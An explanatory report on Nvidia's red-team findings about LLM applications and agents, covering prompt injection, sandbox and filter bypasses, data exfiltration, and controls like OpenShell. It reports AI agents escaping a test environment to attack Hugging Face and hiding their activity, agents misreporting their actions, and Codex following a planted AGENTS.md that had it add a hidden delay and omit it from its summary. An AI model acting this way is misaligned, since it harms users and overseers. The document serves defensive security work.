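PandasAI, a library for asking questions about data in plain English, uses a language model to turn each question into Python code, then runs the code. Its developers filtered the code by restricting which other libraries it could use. Nvidia's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) describes how the red team got round this filter while reviewing one of Nvidia's own analytics workflows. The approved libraries load further libraries for their own use, including some that can send commands to the operating system, so code that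 used only approved libraries could send those commands through them.

The flaw is CVE-2024-12366, and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.8. It took a long time to resolve:

- **29 April 2023:** an outside researcher publicly reported an initial issue.
- **27 June 2024:** Nvidia reported additional issues to the maintainers.
- **16 July 2024:** the maintainers released changes that addressed Nvidia's example attack.
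- **25 November 2024:** Nvidia sent them an updated attack that still worked.
- **11 February 2025:** the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers handle such reports, published the flaw.

CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) lists versions 2.4.3 and earlier as affected. PandasAI's maintainers added a choice of security settings, a sandbox, and a component that uses a language model to check whether the code is safe. Nvidia thinks attackers can get past that check too. The sandbox is a better remedy, but it is an optional extension, so an application is protected only if its developer uses it.

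Harang appears to have described the same case in his Black Hat talk *Practical LLM Security* (2024). The attack had five layers, including one to get past a check that questions were on topic and another to escape the limits on Python. The application showed users its intermediate results, including those of the topic check, which presumably helped the attackers see which layer to fix. Harang's short-term remedy was to block the release. That fits Nvidia's policy of postponing releases, although his slides don't show whether Nvidia postponed this one.

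### Why isolation works better than filtering

A filter has to predict what a program will do from its code. This is hard in Python because a program can assemble the name of a function while it runs, so the forbidden word never appears in the code. A filter might block os, a standard library for operating system commands, but not subprocess, which can do much the same job. Even if it blocks both, some approved library may contain another route, and an attacker needs only one that the developers missed.

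A sandbox runs code somewhere with nothing valuable to reach, so it doesn't have to recognise malicious code, and an attacker gains very little even from a trick the developers never thought of. Harang describes the offer to an attacker as "Enjoy your shell. With no external network. For the next 30 seconds." (A shell is a program that accepts operating system commands.) Nvidia still recommends filters as an extra layer because they stop careless attacks.

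Sandboxes can have flaws, and they protect only what is outside them. If the company puts its whole payroll file in the sandbox so that the chatbot can calculate an average, malicious code can read every salary. Besides restricting the code, the company needs to limit the data it puts in the sandbox.

Nvidia's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly*, from December 2024, proposes using the web browser, a sandbox nearly every user already has, to run the Python code a model writes. Browsers routinely run code from strangers, and they stop web pages from reading files on the user's computer or switching on the camera without permission. The Python code runs in Pyodide, a version of Python that works in WebAssembly, which is a compact code format that browsers can run.

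With this design, a request for a chart goes through these steps:

1. The user asks for the chart, and the application adds any context the model needs.
2. The model writes the Python code.
3. The application puts the code into a web page together with Pyodide and sends the page to the user, without running the code itself.
4. The user's browser runs the code and displays the chart.

Malicious code then either fails because Pyodide lacks something it needs or runs inside the browser's sandbox, where it can't reach the company's server or other users' sessions. The company also saves computing power. Nvidia considers the design lighter than virtual machines, which imitate a whole separate computer, and more robust than filters.

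The remaining risk falls on the user who requested the chart. That is fair if they wrote the attack, but with indirect prompt injection they are the victim. A browser sandbox protects the computer from the page but does much less to protect other information on the same page. If the chart appears beside the conversation, malicious code could probably read the conversation and send it elsewhere unless developers display the chart separately and restrict which servers it can contact. The design also suits only data that the user is allowed to see, because the browser needs a copy.

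garak would probably have missed all of these flaws in a scan of the bare model. Repeating a piece of code is normal behaviour, and so is writing Python for someone who wants to analyse data. Some garak probes do test whether a model will produce code that exploits other software. A hit on one of those would be a useful warning, but it would look the same whether the application displayed the code or ran it.

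Scanning the whole application would have helped only a little more. Derczynski and colleagues exclude both code execution and access control from garak's scope. Nvidia's attack on the analytics workflow needed layers written for that application, which a fixed list of prompts wouldn't contain. Garak would also have had trouble detecting success, because its detectors check replies and the final command in Nvidia's published example only creates an empty file on the server. An adaptive probe such as AgentBreaker might have found a way in, but someone would still have had to check the server.

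### Retrieval: who can read and who can write

In a retrieval application, people can get hold of documents they were never meant to see. Nvidia commonly sees this happen in three ways:

- The permissions were already wrong in the original source, such as a shared drive, and the application copied the mistake.
- The application reads the source through an account that can see everything, then fails to apply each user's own limits.
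- Somebody loses access to a document at the source, but the application's copy takes time to catch up.

Harang said that people are terrible at maintaining permissions and that retrieval applications are really good at search. Wrong permissions often go unnoticed because nobody comes across the document. If a manager once shared the salary spreadsheet with all staff by mistake, employees would have had to guess that it existed and search for it, but the chatbot finds it as soon as someone asks what a colleague earns.

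He recommended leaving out badly organised sources until someone has cleaned them up, and training employees to label sensitive documents. He also suggested using the chatbot to find documents with the wrong permissions. The 2025 advice adds an early review of how the application passes on each user's permissions.

Write access causes a different problem, because anyone who can add a document can try to give the model instructions. Nvidia illustrates this with an application that answers questions about people's favourite books, using preferences that users enter in a form. Without breaking into anything, an attacker can use the same form to tell the model to ignore all other evidence and give the same title for everyone. When somebody then asks about Sonia Young, who likes Sherlock Holmes, the application names the attacker's book.

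The same weakness is more serious in an application that searches email, because anyone who knows an employee's address can add to what the model reads. Harang described a case in which an attacker silently shared a malicious Google document with one victim. Only that person's results changed, and an attack this narrow is hard for a company to notice.

An attacker can also target a chosen topic. Harang cited *Phantom*, a 2024 paper by Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, in which the attacker writes text that the search system will match to that topic and adds instructions that can make the model refuse to answer, write something hostile, or repeat everything else it has retrieved. Harang advised against using an off-the-shelf embedding model, the component that matches questions to documents. He gave no reason in his slides, but an attacker could test the attack on their own copy of a public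 embedding model.

These flaws are hard to fix because the products are often useful precisely because they draw on text that many people can write. An email assistant, for example, needs to read messages from outsiders. Nvidia suggests some compromises. The company deploying a chatbot could keep outside email as a separate source and let employees choose whether to search only their own documents, those from colleagues, or everything. For questions about personnel policy, the chatbot could use a small set of official documents that few people can edit. Harang also recommended linking each answer to its sources so that users can check them. In a narrow application like the one about books, developers can limit the length and format of each entry.

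A scan of the bare model can't find errors in read permissions, because the model has no documents. It can help test for weaknesses to planted instructions, because garak includes probes for indirect prompt injection. The results would suggest how readily the model follows such instructions once it receives them, but not whether an outsider can get them to the model.

An ordinary garak scan of the whole application would also miss most permission errors, because garak sends its prompts through whatever account the tester gives it, and no standard detector checks what that account is allowed to see. A polite, accurate reply that reveals a colleague's salary would therefore pass the scan.

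The company could write its own probe to test whether the chatbot leaks restricted documents. It would create a document containing a unique made-up phrase, deny the test account access to it, and ask the chatbot about its contents. A simple detector could search the answers for the phrase, and any match would be a real leak. To test write access, the company would use an outside account to plant a harmless instruction, then ask related questions from an employee's account. Garak doesn't set up the accounts and documents, so the company would have to do this important part of both tests itself.

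### Links and images that carry data out

Planted instructions become more dangerous when the application displays images and links from the model's replies, because the web addresses in them can carry part of the conversation to an attacker's server. If an outsider's email contains such instructions, an employee could trigger the leak just by asking the chatbot to summarise the day's messages.

This flaw has been public since at least April 2023, when Willison (2023) described a version by Roman Samoilenko in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. Nvidia, however, credits the researcher Johann Rehberger with publishing it in mid-2023. OpenAI started to address it in December 2023. In January 2024, Willison reported that Amazon had fixed a similar leak in its business chatbot, Amazon Q, by preventing it from producing links at all. Nvidia's red team was still finding the flaw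 in October 2025.

Harang's team demonstrated a version with an ordinary link. Their planted text got the link past a component meant to remove links, then prompted the user to click for more information.

Nvidia lists four remedies and recommends using at least one:

- Use a content security policy, a set of rules that the application sends to the browser, to allow images only from approved sites.
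- Show users the full address of a link before they open it, or make them copy and paste it.
- Remove Markdown, HTML and web addresses from the model's replies.
- As a last resort, display only plain text.

The first two seem the most practical because they let users see charts and follow sources, and they don't depend on recognising every form of attack. Removing dangerous text from replies has the same problem as filtering code, as Harang's team showed when they got past the link remover.

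A scan of the bare model is most useful for this finding, because garak has a family of tier 1 probes for it. Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, which produced a dangerous image address in 81 of 256 replies, also did badly on the probe for clickable links, with hits in 72 of 256 replies, or 28% (AVID, 2026). OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b passed the image probe on all 256 replies, according to another AVID record (2026).

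A company could reasonably prefer gpt-oss-20b on this point, but neither model's result shows whether the company's application leaks data. Kimi's dangerous addresses do little harm if the chat window loads images only from approved sites, but if it loads them from anywhere, one failure by gpt-oss-20b is enough to cause a leak. Even if the 256 replies were independent, a perfect score would rule out only failure rates above about 1.2%, and only for prompts like garak's.

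Scanning the whole application could produce a false alarm if the protection is in the browser. The reply would still contain the image address, so garak would record a hit even though no data would leave. If the application instead removes the image before replying, garak correctly records a pass. A tester could check a hit by using an image address on a server they control, opening the reply in a normal browser, and seeing whether the server receives a request.

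### What response times can reveal

An application can also leak one user's question to another without displaying any of it. Nvidia's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* (2025) explains how this can happen when users share a server. As a model processes a prompt, it calculates intermediate results called keys and values, which many servers store in a KV cache. If the next prompt begins with the same words, the server can reuse the results for those words and reply faster. An attacker can therefore test guesses about earlier prompts by timing the replies.

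In Nvidia's example, one user asks a travel assistant for a holiday plan for Orlando in August. An attacker then asks for similar plans and times the replies:

| Attacker's guess | Shared wording before the first difference | Expected speed |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta in June | Everything before the city | Slowest |
| Orlando in June | Everything up to the month | Faster |
| Orlando in August | The whole request | Fastest |

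The attacker can guess one part at a time. With 100 possible cities and 12 months, there are 1,200 combinations, but an attacker who finds the city first needs at most 112 guesses. In practice, the guessing doesn't divide so cleanly into steps, because servers store the results in blocks.

The leak can extend to text that the application adds. If the application puts the date after the user's question, an attacker can type the question followed by a guessed date. A fast reply suggests that somebody asked it that day. If the application adds private records based on who is asking, an attacker might test guesses about those too. The server usually discards the least recently used cache entries first, so a fast reply also suggests that the earlier request was fairly recent.

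The time saved by the cache is hard to measure. Network delays vary, servers often group several requests together, and an outside tool can take longer than the time saved. Repeating a guess doesn't help much, because the attacker's own first attempt may be in the cache. Nvidia thinks the signal could still be strong enough on a quiet server with short prompts and no tools. It explains the flaw with a made-up assistant, so its post is weaker evidence than the PandasAI case that attackers could exploit a real product.

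Reordering the prompt removes much of the risk. Nvidia recommends putting the developer's instructions first, followed by an identifier for the user or session, any retrieved documents, and the user's question. The cache can reuse results only up to the point where two prompts first differ. Two users' prompts share the developer's instructions but differ at the identifier, so the server has to process everything from there afresh. The identifier must be hard to guess, or an attacker who could place text early in the prompt might imitate it. It should also change periodically and contain nothing personal.

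The company would still save time on the instructions that start every conversation with its chatbot, but not on documents that many employees ask about. A stricter remedy is to give each customer or session a separate cache, or to turn off sharing for sensitive work. Nvidia's software for running models reuses cached results across requests by default, according to *KV Cache System*, but developers can turn this off. Nvidia also advises watching for long runs of nearly identical requests.

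garak's detectors score the content of replies and ignore how long they took. Every reply in the travel example is a harmless holiday plan, so garak would record only passes for the bare model and for the application. The result would be the same after the company fixed the leak.

### Harang's general lessons

Harang's main advice was to treat all model output as if an attacker had written it. He used "attacker" to mean anyone who can get text into the prompt, which for the company's chatbot could include job applicants and strangers who send email. Developers should therefore protect the tools that receive the model's output as carefully as a service open to the internet.

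Nvidia's 2023 post turns this into a strict rule. When several people have contributed text to a prompt, any resulting action should use the lowest permission level any of them has. If the company chatbot has just read an email from a stranger, it shouldn't be able to look up staff records until it starts a new task. The rule would make the chatbot less convenient, but it would prevent an attacker from using an email to exploit the employee's access.

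Guardrails can leak information too. Harang gave the example of a company whose guardrail blocks any mention of a secret project. A user asks about "project c" and then "project cass", and the chatbot replies each time that it found nothing. When the user tries "project cassiterite", the chatbot refuses to discuss it, which confirms the name. Harang recommended keeping the secret documents away from the model. He considered guardrails useful for managing conversations with well-meaning users, but generally less effective as security.

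A garak detector that looks for refusals would count the revealing reply as a pass, so it would miss the leak. It could also count the two harmless replies as hits if it didn't recognise them as refusals.

Data can also leak through logs. In one of Harang's examples, someone keeps notes on job interviews on a company laptop and builds a retrieval application that sends them to a model in the cloud to be summarized. The model provider's logs then contain long extracts from the notes, which a scan of the model's replies could not detect. Harang thought it best not to log prompts or replies at all, and to put this in the contract with the provider.

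Harang also disagreed with garak's maintainers about jailbreaks. They put jailbreak probes in their top tier, while he wrote on a slide that jailbreaking is "still not a security issue" unless you "really squint hard". Two of garak's authors, Derczynski and Galinkin, were his colleagues, and another slide lists them among Nvidia's AI red team and product security staff. The two positions are closer for a chatbot with tools, because Harang too regarded output that an attacker can control as the main danger.

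### How far selected cases can be trusted

The red team's strongest reports are easy to believe because others have confirmed them. Several researchers found the LangChain maths flaw, CERT published the PandasAI flaw, and the developers of both libraries changed their software. Each report also explains how the attack works, so another company can check whether its own application has the same design.

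The reports don't show how common any of these flaws are. Nvidia says only that it assessed "dozens" of applications, and it doesn't publish how many had each flaw. It may also be using "most significant" to describe the damage a flaw can do more than how often it occurs. TechTarget's *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024) reports that Harang named insecure plug-ins and indirect prompt injection as two of the biggest problems, but it gives no rates either.

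The applications aren't a random sample either. Harang noted that retrieval applications were over-represented in his talk because they are among the most common ones the team sees. A bank or hospital might use different designs and make different mistakes. Nvidia also chooses what to publish. It disclosed the LangChain flaws with the developers' approval, after they had removed the affected plug-ins. Unfixed flaws are presumably less likely to be published, and the case reports don't include applications in which the team found no flaws.

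For the same reason, the reports can't show whether developers are getting better. In 2026, Nvidia reported that in six months of assessing AI agents, its red team still found missing access controls and tools that could run arbitrary code. This shows that the flaws have persisted, but the report would look the same if they had become much rarer.

*A Safety and Security Framework (2025)*, a study by researchers at Nvidia and the security company Lakera AI, examines one application in depth. The researchers used AI models to attack Nvidia's AI-Q Research Assistant in a sandbox and published more than ten thousand records of attack and defence runs, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack*. Outsiders can use the records to study how often attacks succeed against AI-Q, but not against other applications. To find out how common the red team's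 three flaws are, researchers would have to run the same tests on many applications, chosen before anyone knew which were vulnerable.

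## Case reports: flaws in coding tools and other agents, and the controls proposed

In an agent, the model decides some of the steps that a developer would set in advance in a simple retrieval application, so it is harder to work out where an attacker's text could end up. Nvidia's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, from February 2025, sorts applications into four levels according to how hard this is.

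### Levels of autonomy

| Level | How the application works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One request produces one reply from one model | A bare model on a server |
| 1 | One request triggers several steps in an order that never changes | A fixed series of models that screens possible drugs |
| 2 | The model chooses whether or how to use a tool, but only at points the developer has fixed | A company's retrieval application |
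| 3 | The model chooses freely which tools to use, revises its own plan and decides when to stop | An agent that operates a computer |

A level 1 application has one path from request to result. A level 2 application with three decision points and three options at each has 27 paths, and a developer could check them all. A level 3 agent works in a loop, in which it takes an action, reads the result and chooses again. With five tools, it could follow nearly ten million different sequences in ten steps, and it has no ten-step limit.

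A higher autonomy level makes an application harder to analyse, but not necessarily more dangerous. In Nvidia's experience, the risk comes mostly from the tools. If an agent has no tool for sensitive actions, such as making a purchase, sending an email or moving a robot, an attacker who controls it can do little more than mislead its user, however freely the agent plans. A level 1 application that makes payments can also be fairly safe, provided that text from outsiders never reaches the payment step.

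### An agent that reads and sends email

Nvidia recommends tracing how untrusted data moves through an application, which it calls taint tracing. Once a task has taken in untrusted data, the application marks everything that follows as untrusted. It then either blocks sensitive tools or asks the user to authorise each use.

The company's chatbot might handle email at any of three levels. At level 1, it sends an employee a summary of their new messages every morning. A planted instruction could falsify the summary but couldn't change who receives it. At level 2, the model labels each message as an invoice, a meeting or something else, and the application forwards invoices to the accounts department. An attacker could get a message forwarded to the wrong department, but not to an outside address.

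At level 3, the employee can ask for anything. Suppose she asks the chatbot to find the check-in time in an email from her hotel and send it to her colleague Priya.

| Step | What the chatbot does | Untrusted data so far? | Can it send email? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the employee's request | No | Yes |
| 2 | Looks up Priya in the staff directory | No | Yes |
| 3 | Reads the email from the hotel | Yes | Only with approval |
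| 4 | Reads the employee's own travel notes | Yes | Only with approval |
| 5 | Drafts the message to Priya | Yes | The employee checks it and approves |

If the hotel's email contained an instruction to send the travel notes to a stranger, the employee would see an unfamiliar address at step 5. The mark stays at step 4, even though the notes are her own, because the planted instruction is still in the model's context. The mark also has to carry over to anything the chatbot saves, or the chatbot could write the attacker's instruction into its memory and read it back the next day as trusted text.

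Nvidia says that taint tracing is almost intractable at level 3, yet recommends it there. The advice makes sense if the application does the tracing while the agent runs. Nobody can list in advance every way a stranger's email could lead the agent to send a message, but a program can easily record that the agent has opened such an email. This method is crude because it treats the rest of the task as suspect, so an email assistant would end nearly every useful task by asking for approval.

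A garak scan could estimate how often the chatbot follows instructions planted in emails. This would be useful because a more resistant model would produce fewer malicious drafts for the employee to review. But the scan covers only the wordings it tried, while the approval step applies however the attacker words the message.

### A coding assistant that trusts a project's contributors

Coding assistants are usually level 3 agents that run on a programmer's own computer. Becca Lynch and Rich Harang of Nvidia demonstrated attacks on two such agents in *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk at Black Hat in August 2025. Nvidia described the tests that October in *From Assistant to Adversary*.

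The red team created a fake open-source Python project. Anyone can usually report a bug in an open-source project or propose a change to its code (a pull request). Programmers ask their coding assistants to deal with both, so a stranger can get an assistant to read their text without breaking into anything.

The first attack was a false bug report with a command that supposedly reproduced the problem but actually downloaded and ran the red team's code. Anthropic's demonstration computer-using agent followed the report and gave the testers remote control of the machine. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, recognised the danger, warned the user and refused.

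For the second attack, the red team moved the malicious code into a Python package and proposed adding the package to the project. When a user asked Cursor to review the proposed changes, it installed the project's packages to test the changes. The code ran during installation and gave the testers control of the user's computer.

Installing packages is a normal part of reviewing a change, so the attack could work without Cursor disobeying anyone. A scan with obviously malicious commands might have recorded only passes for Cursor, and those results would have been correct. The second attack would also be hard to detect from Cursor's replies, because Cursor could truthfully report that it had installed the packages and run the tests. Nvidia suggests garak for this kind of agent only to "help test for known prompt injection issues".

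Anthropic had already warned users that its demonstration version was vulnerable to prompt injection and should run only in an isolated environment. Expert Insights' *NVIDIA Demonstrates AI Agent Exploits* reports that Cursor now lets business customers turn off its auto-run feature, which executes commands without asking. These customers can also run agents in a sandbox or, according to Nvidia, limit automatic execution to a list of approved commands. It is unclear whether Cursor added any of these controls because of Nvidia's tests.

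The list of approved commands is the weakest of these protections, because a programmer who wants a useful assistant will approve the command that installs packages, which is the one the red team exploited. Nvidia prefers fixed workflows or human approval of sensitive actions. If an agent must work without supervision, Nvidia recommends a separate virtual machine with little access to the network or to company data.

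### A dependency that rewrites the agent's instructions

Many coding agents read a file called AGENTS.md, which contains a project's instructions for them, such as how to name things and which tests to run. Nvidia's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (April 2026) describes what happened when a malicious package replaced that file.

The red team tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a small program that printed a greeting and depended on a package the red team had written. A user asked Codex to change the greeting. While Codex was preparing the project, the package detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote a new instruction file, AGENTS.md. Codex followed the instructions and added a five-minute delay to the program. It also added a comment instructing any AI model summarising the change not to mention the delay, and the summary left the delay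 out.

Nvidia reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked how much risk the attack added beyond that of an ordinary malicious package, and whether a reviewer would see the change in the code. Nvidia replied that AI could help attackers adapt and that manual review has limits. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk, and said it planned no changes.

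OpenAI reasons that anyone who can get a malicious package into a project can already run code there. Nvidia calls this "a fair assessment", though it considers the attack a new dimension of an old problem. I think both are right. The package could have delayed the program without Codex. But a team that discovers a malicious package normally removes it, and a delay that Codex had written into the team's own code would remain.

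The flaw was that a package could write to AGENTS.md, a file whose instructions Codex is supposed to follow. A model scan would have been little help, because the model was working as intended when it obeyed the file, and one that ignored it would be a worse assistant.

Nvidia recommends fixing the exact version of every package, checking packages before use, restricting who can write to AGENTS.md, and setting alerts for unexpected changes. It also suggests using security agents to review code written by other agents, since people can't keep up with the volume, and it lists garak and guardrails last. Reviewing code with agents needs care, because the model that wrote the misleading summary was also reading another agent's code and was deceived by a comment in it.

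### The AI Kill Chain

Security teams often describe an attack as a chain of stages, because a defender can stop it by blocking any one stage. Nvidia's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, from September 2025, applies this approach to AI applications. Its main example is a retrieval application that draws on private documents and comments from a public forum.

| Stage | What the attacker does in the example | How a defender could break the chain |
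|---|---|---|
| Recon | Studies the application and learns that it collects forum comments | Limit access, remove details from error messages, and watch for probing |
| Poison | Writes a forum post with hidden instructions | Clean public text and strip out invisible characters before storing it |
| Hijack | Waits until another user's question retrieves the post, and the model obeys it | Process public and private documents in separate calls to the model |
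| Persist | Relies on the post remaining in the database | Log which sources each answer used, and delete the bad one |
| Impact | Receives private data when the user's browser loads a web address in the reply | Remove web addresses, or let the browser contact only approved sites |

Agents add a loop that Nvidia calls iterate/pivot. An attacker who has hijacked an agent can use it to poison other data, replace its goals, or make it fetch new instructions at each step. The loop doesn't arise in the example application because it is only level 1. To break the loop, Nvidia recommends restricting the agent's tools, comparing its plans with the user's original request, and requiring human approval when it tries to extend its own access.

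Nvidia calls hijack the critical point because that is where the attacker gains control. A garak scan tests a model at this stage by sending it the attacker's text in a prompt and using a detector to check whether the model obeyed. The scan doesn't show whether strangers can post to the forum, how long their posts stay in the database, or which sites the browser will contact. Because garak is free, an attacker could also use it during recon to find out which prompts work.

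Defences at the impact stage seem the most dependable, for the same reason that a sandbox is safer than a filter. In the Cursor case, blocking connections to unknown servers could have stopped the testers from gaining remote control, even after Cursor installed the package.

Researchers outside Nvidia also describe these attacks in stages. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) that prompt injection has grown over three years from isolated tricks into multistep attacks that resemble malware. If they are right, a test with one prompt and one reply covers a shrinking part of the problem.

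### What the red team found in 2026

Nvidia's red team spent six months assessing agents, most of which people used through chat. The agents it exploited typically had one or more of four flaws, according to Nvidia's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026): they answered people they shouldn't have, ran arbitrary code, could connect to any server, or had passwords and access keys within reach in plain text.

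The most common defence was an instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes backed by a second model that judged its inputs or outputs. The red team got past these defences in three ways. It claimed to be debugging the system or to have administrator rights, and the agents regularly complied. It worked up to a forbidden request in small steps. It also asked for ordinary actions, such as installing a package, that had harmful side effects.

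Judge models have particular trouble with package installation, because they tend to accept the commands that programmers use every day. Newer models are harder to manipulate, but Nvidia believes that people with enough time and expertise can still subvert nearly all of them.

Agents that ignored unauthorised users were significantly harder to test. When an agent couldn't connect to outside servers, the testers had to work entirely through the conversation and restart it when the agent began to refuse, which was slower and less reliable. They still got some passwords, because the agent could read them and eventually typed them into the chat. Blocking outside connections therefore can't make up for leaving a password where the agent can find it.

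Nvidia again doesn't report how many agents had each flaw or how often each control stopped an attack. It calls the controls "highly effective" when developers configure and enforce them properly, but this is a judgement by experienced attackers rather than a measurement.

### Mandatory and recommended controls

The red team's fullest set of rules is *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which Nvidia published in January 2026. It applies mainly to coding agents and makes three controls mandatory. Nvidia explains the reason for each control but says less about what the agent can no longer do, although much of that can be inferred from what the control blocks.

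| Mandatory control | Reason | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to approved places | Stops an attacker from taking data out or controlling the machine remotely | The agent needs approval to use a new website or service |
| Block writing to files outside the project's folder | Some files elsewhere run automatically, which gives an attacker a way out of the sandbox | The agent can't install tools for the whole computer or change its settings without help |
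| Block all changes to the agent's own configuration files | These files direct the agent and can contain commands that run outside the sandbox | The user has to edit them by hand |

The third rule has no exceptions, even if the user approves one. It would have blocked the attack on Codex if the operating system had enforced it. The malicious package wrote to AGENTS.md directly, so a rule that checked only Codex's editing tool would have missed the change. Nvidia wants the operating system to enforce such rules because its limits cover every program in the sandbox, while an application can inspect a command before running it but can't monitor what the resulting program does.

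Nvidia recommends six further controls without making them mandatory.

| Recommended control | Reason | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Block reading files outside the project's folder | Hides passwords and other projects from an attacker | The agent may lack settings it needs to reproduce the programmer's environment |
| Put the whole code editor and everything it starts in the sandbox | Add-ons and automatic commands often run outside it | Some add-ons may stop working |
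| Give the sandbox its own operating system kernel | A flaw in a shared kernel could expose the whole computer | Some extra computing, often modest beside the cost of running the model |
| Ask for approval every time an action would break the rules | An attacker could reuse an approval that the user gave for a good reason | More interruptions |
| Supply only the passwords and keys that a task needs | Limits what an attacker can steal | Somebody has to set this up for each kind of task |
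| Delete and rebuild the sandbox regularly | Stops code and secrets from building up | Time lost on each rebuild |

Nvidia recognises a problem with the fourth control, which is that people who have to approve action after action start approving without reading. But if the application remembers an approval, a later attack can exploit it. Nvidia's compromise is to make approval requests rare. The agent can read and write freely in its project folder, apart from configuration files, and use a short list of approved exceptions. The company forbids the most dangerous actions outright, so that no employee can approve them by mistake. All other actions need the user's approval.

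By July, Nvidia was treating some of these points more strictly. In January, it had only recommended keeping unneeded secrets away from an agent. In July, it wrote that developers should "never" give an agent access to persistent ones. It also put access control at the top of its list, which probably reflects the change from coding tools on one person's computer to chat agents that a whole company can reach. The July list is in rough order of importance and doesn't separate mandatory items from optional ones:

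1. Let only specific, authenticated people use the agent.
2. Run its commands only in a sandbox that it can't reconfigure.
3. Block outgoing connections except those a task requires.
4. Keep secrets in a separate manager, and issue short-lived keys when needed.
5. Install packages only from approved sources.
6. Provide only the tools that the job requires.
7. Limit permanent storage, and never let the agent write where another program will run the file.
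8. Use recent, leading models, especially as judges.

The choice of model ranks last, so even a perfect scan result would address only the least important item. The fifth rule would have stopped the attack on Cursor, as long as the red team's package wasn't on an approved source. The rule's drawback is that programmers sometimes need packages that nobody has approved yet.

Fixed rules are also much easier to test than a model's behaviour. If the operating system blocks the company's agent from writing to its configuration file, it will block the same attempt again, however persuasive the next prompt is. A tester still has to look for paths the rule doesn't cover, but doesn't need to test each one many times.

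These controls don't cover everything, so a scan still has some value. The January guidance excludes harm from inaccurate or manipulated output, which Nvidia considers the user's responsibility. A coding agent in a perfect sandbox can still write a hidden flaw into the project, because writing code there is its job. Similarly, if an email agent is allowed to email two customers, no network rule will stop it from sending one customer's confidential file to the other. garak probes could help the company choose a model that is less likely to do this, though people would still need to check important actions.

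Some outside organisations pass on the January guidance. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, an advice page for developer teams, calls the mandatory controls "The Three Non-Negotiables". Its advice is based on Nvidia's, so it isn't independent evidence that the controls work.

### Moving the controls into infrastructure

A company with hundreds of agents can't rely on every developer to apply these rules correctly. Nvidia's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* therefore proposes moving agents from employees' computers to workspaces that the company manages. Each user gets a separate virtual machine. The company blocks outgoing connections by default, keeps central logs, and requires a person to approve any action that changes something. A second phase adds a sandbox inside the workspace and keeps passwords out of the agent's reach.

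In the summer of 2026, Nvidia's safety and security teams set out the principle behind this design in *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*. The paper distinguishes behavioural controls, which influence what an agent tries to do, from infrastructure controls, which limit what it can do. Instructions, safety training and the program that runs the agent's loop are behavioural. Nvidia's rule for combining the two is "Above proposes; below decides." For example, the model can request to send a file, but a separate system decides whether to allow it. Warning signs about an agent's behaviour may reduce its access but must never increase it.

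By this division, garak measures behaviour. A good result could justify choosing one model over another, but under Nvidia's rule the model shouldn't get extra permissions because of it.

Nvidia built the idea into its Open Agent Safety Platform, launched on 28 September 2026. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes the platform's two main parts. OpenShell is free, open-source software that runs agents in sandboxes and enforces rules on their access to files, networks and programs. Sentry monitors agents from a separate chip, Nvidia's BlueField-4, and can cut off any that try to get past the software.

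OpenShell pairs each sandbox with a supervisor that checks outgoing requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*. Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* reports that the supervisor can let an agent read from a service but not change anything there, and that the rules also cover any programs or further agents that agent starts. OpenShell can also keep the real passwords outside the sandbox. Together, these features cover most of the red team's July list.

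Sentry is for when an agent breaks out of the software. In one of Nvidia's designs, the BlueField chip sits on the only route between the agent and its model. The agent has to contact the model for each new decision, so cutting that route should stop it from planning further, although a program it had already started might keep running. Nvidia says Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds, but the agent could send out a short password in less time, so Sentry can't replace the rules that keep passwords away from the agent.

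OpenShell also keeps its own record of what the agent did and which requests it allowed or refused, so a test need not rely on the agent's account of events. Nvidia (2026) noted in its launch post that some agents involved in recent incidents had misreported what they did. A garak detector that read only the agent's reply could record a pass in such a case.

The requirements depend on how much of the platform a company uses. OpenShell can run on other makers' processors, but Sentry needs supported Nvidia hardware. Someone also has to write the rules, and Nvidia acknowledges that these can be wrong. If they are too loose, the platform will allow an attack, and if they are too strict, employees will have to approve requests constantly. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to the workplace chat service Slack so that people can approve extra permissions there, which is convenient but also makes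 careless approval easier.

### Could it have stopped the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a restricted test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to complete a cybersecurity benchmark, and they combined several security flaws with stolen passwords to reach Hugging Face's live systems, according to Digital Trends. *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (ABC News, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity, citing an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

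Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, told reporters that "from what we know", the new platform "could have stopped the breach". He added that AI companies would have had to be using it for their evaluations early on, as quoted in *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* (Kobie, 2026). Kobie's own summary and The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* both overstate his claim by changing "could have" to "would have".

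The claim is plausible because the agents needed a route to the internet and working passwords, and the platform restricts both. Nvidia's guidance puts tests of leading models in its strictest category, which blocks all communication by default and automatically isolates any agent that misbehaves. An agent that escaped the software would still have had to get past Sentry.

But OpenAI already had a restricted environment, and its agents found a way out. OpenShell is also software, so agents that can combine several unknown flaws might find some in it. Whether it would have contained them depends on the rules OpenAI had written and on whether every route out passed through a checkpoint. Nvidia has also said that agents can stray from their task when something blocks them, so a barrier may prompt an agent to look for a gap in it.

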